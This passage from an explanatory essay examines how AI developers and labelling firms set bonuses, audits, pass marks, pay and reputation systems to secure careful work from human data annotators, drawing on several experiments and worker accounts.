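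Changing the pass mark over a wide range made less difference. Workers found 1.2 more mistakes than the group without a bonus when the mark was 75% of what others found, and 1.1 more when it was 25%, although the second result could more easily be due to chance. A mark of 100% was not clearly better than no bonus, perhaps because some people gave up.

Workers who needed to find "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who needed to find 25%, although 25% of the 20 mistakes is also five. Neither group knew how many mistakes there were, so those with the percentage target may have aimed higher. This fits the earlier point that providers can work just hard enough to earn a threshold bonus only if they know where the threshold is.

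### A bonus for checking AI suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a bonus on work closer to current AI-assisted labelling. It asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI system had suggested the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong. Everyone earned £1.95. Half could win another 75 pence by finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this bonus didn't improve accuracy.

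This bonus was a weak incentive. It was worth about 7.5 pence to the average participant, or 4% of basic pay, while the average proofreader in Ho and colleagues' experiment earned a bonus worth 94% of basic pay. Participants also couldn't know how well they had to do, because the pass mark depended on how well everyone else did.

Participants' ability also seems to have limited their accuracy. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. The time they spent barely correlated with their accuracy, although slower people did somewhat better once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. Better training might have helped more than a larger bonus.

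The experiment does support the assumption that people try to avoid effort. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the others. A developer who asks for a written correction with every rejection may therefore get fewer rejections, even of suggestions that are wrong.

There is still little evidence that bonuses improve preference judgments. The gold-question experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues, for example, had no group without a bonus.

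### How buyers and labelling firms check the work

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them") describes the experience at Mercor of a writer with the pseudonym Katya. A recruiter had advertised copywriting work from $45 an hour. An AI interviewer questioned her about her CV, and Mercor then asked her to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for marking other answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

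Some developers concentrate their checks where errors are likely. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI checked labels for a model that detects harmful text. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a labeller who never marked anything as self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time. For each category, auditors therefore examined ten items that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the current model rated as probably harmful. OpenAI gave the labellers more training when results were poor, and clarified the instructions through regular meetings about disagreements.

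OpenAI also used models to look for wrong labels. It split the data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to flag items in the other half where its prediction differed from the label. Auditors checked a random sample of the flagged items. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, labellers relabelled all the flagged items. This resembles the adaptive contracts described earlier, except that the audit result affects the data and not anyone's pay.

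Apple combines entry tests with continuing audits. Peters and colleagues studied records of 42,611 audited ratings by 751 people. Apple recorded how many attempts each person needed to pass the qualification test and how long ago their account was last deactivated. Apple could evidently suspend raters, but these records don't show whether it did so for poor work.

A developer that outsources the work must also decide how much checking to leave to the supplier. *AIMS.au* (2025), which presents a dataset about companies' efforts against modern slavery, used a labelling firm that interviewed and trained annotators. The firm gave them unfamiliar test documents at intervals to check that they remained consistent. The research team's own experts then validated the work, and the team's contract with the firm required fair pay for the annotators.

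### What the work pays

Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS reports $400 an hour for lawyers, almost nine times the starting rate in Katya's advertisement. Research teams often pay much less. The table compares the terms for people paid to supply or judge data in four AI research papers: *MRMR* (2025), *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) and *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026).

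| Project | Basic pay | Bonus or entry requirement |
|---|---|---|
| *MRMR* | $7 an hour | Pay adjustment of about 10% for quality |
| *Beyond Fact Retrieval* | $5 for 40 items, or about $10 an hour | At least 9 out of 10 on an entry test |
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | $12 an hour | Approval rating of at least 95% |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | 50 to 70 cents per exam question | Bonuses for covering more subjects and for extra work on the exam files |

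Of these four schemes, only the one in *MRMR* changes pay according to quality. Questions took ten minutes on average, so the adjustment was about 12 cents per question, on pay of $1.17. That is proportionally as small as the 5-cent proofreading bonus that made little difference.

Full review can be affordable for this kind of work. Validating a label for *MRMR* took four minutes, which would cost about 47 cents at the same hourly rate. Checking everything is also the best policy under the simple model if the annotator's whole ten minutes counts as the cost of care, because a check then costs less than c/Δ however large the accuracy gap is. In *Beyond Fact Retrieval*, a second person likewise labelled every item.

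The bonuses in *INCLUDE-2.0* reward things that are easy to count. After the first 2,000 questions, the scheme pays $50 for each further 1,000, so the pay for each additional question falls from about 70 cents to 5 cents. A contributor who continues has little reason to spend long on each question.

### A scheme that combines most of these tools

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter process to collect detailed descriptions of videos. An AI model wrote a draft, a person explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it. More than 600 people with experience of film-making or similar work applied. They took six rounds of exams covering over 150 videos, and the project selected the top 3%, who then did a month of paid training.

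Reviewers promoted from among the best annotators then checked every item. Annotators earned a bonus when the reviewer found no errors, and reviewers earned one for each valid correction. The reviewers' bonus gives them a reason to carry out the promised checks, but also to find fault with good work, so annotators could see all the corrections and appeal to the project's managers.

The review greatly improved the data. A model trained on the reviewed work could tell an improved description from the original draft 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% after training on the annotators' work before review. This comparison measures the effect of the reviewers' corrections. Cen and colleagues did not test whether the bonuses made anyone more careful.

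### Removal and reputation as incentives

In the basic model, checks can be less frequent when a worker who fails one also risks losing future work. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which image labellers on the freelancing site Upwork were told that top performers could return for later projects at a higher rate. Such a promise lets a principal offer a large reward without paying a large bonus on any one item.

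The threat of removal is weaker when the job may soon end anyway. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. When Mercor offered her another job on a Sunday evening, she worked until she had to sleep, because she feared this one would disappear too. Insecurity can thus make people work until they are tired, which doesn't necessarily improve their judgments.

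Approval ratings extend the threat to other employers. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), for example, hired only people whose previous employers had approved more than 95% of their work. But a rating depends on how often those employers checked. In the main example, careful work is 90% accurate and the principal checks 56% of items. If the principal rejected every mistake it found, a careful provider's approval rating would be 94.4%, just below the cutoff. If employers checked only 10% of items, that rating would be 99%, and even a careless provider with 50% accuracy would have 95%.

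The same project had five people label each item. When they disagreed too much overall, the researchers discarded all the labels from the person with the lowest estimated competence and repeated this until agreement was high enough. This is cheap because it needs no expert, but on preference items it could remove careful people with unusual tastes and make the remaining group look more reliable than it is.

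### What checks cost the providers

In some online labour markets, an employer can refuse to pay for work and still keep it. In *The Value of Employer Reputation in the Absence of Contract Enforcement*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov ran two experiments on employer reputation in this setting. They first had a worker do tasks for employers with good, bad or no reputations, without telling the worker which was which. The ratings helped predict which employers would fail to pay. The researchers then posted tasks under employer names with different reputations, and those with good reputations attracted workers at nearly twice the rate of those with bad ones.

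Unfair rejections can therefore slow hiring and affect who stays. People with well-paid alternatives can leave most easily, and they may be the most accurate providers. Others have less choice. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who can't find jobs. A firm may keep these workers even if it treats them badly, so a low resignation rate doesn't show that its checks are fair.

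*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, loss of access to work and unclear evaluation criteria among the problems of data workers in the United States. Unclear criteria also weaken the incentives employers offer. If workers can't tell what will pass, they don't expect extra care to improve their chance of being paid, so a bonus gives them no reason to work harder.

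Monitoring is another source of conflict. In October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* reported accusations that the labelling firm Scale AI had spied on people who train AI models. Firms that pay by the hour have a reason to check that people are working, since workers can report hours they didn't work. But recorded time is a poor substitute for checking the answers, and in the emissions experiment it barely predicted accuracy.

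Employers also have a reason to keep the right to reject work, because people found fewer spelling mistakes when their pay was guaranteed. However, this difference seems to disappear when a quality bonus is available. Among proofreaders who could earn the extra dollar, Ho and colleagues found no significant difference between those with guaranteed basic pay and those without it, and average pay was almost the same, at 96 and 97 cents. A developer could therefore guarantee basic pay for a genuine attempt and use the checks only to decide the bonus, but would still need a way to exclude people who submit random answers.

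*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* raised people's pay when a task took longer than expected, so that they still earned $12 an hour. Appeals, which Cen and colleagues allowed, matter most when checks are unreliable, because many of the items that lose pay are then correct. They take up experts' time, but they also show the principal where its checkers or instructions are wrong.
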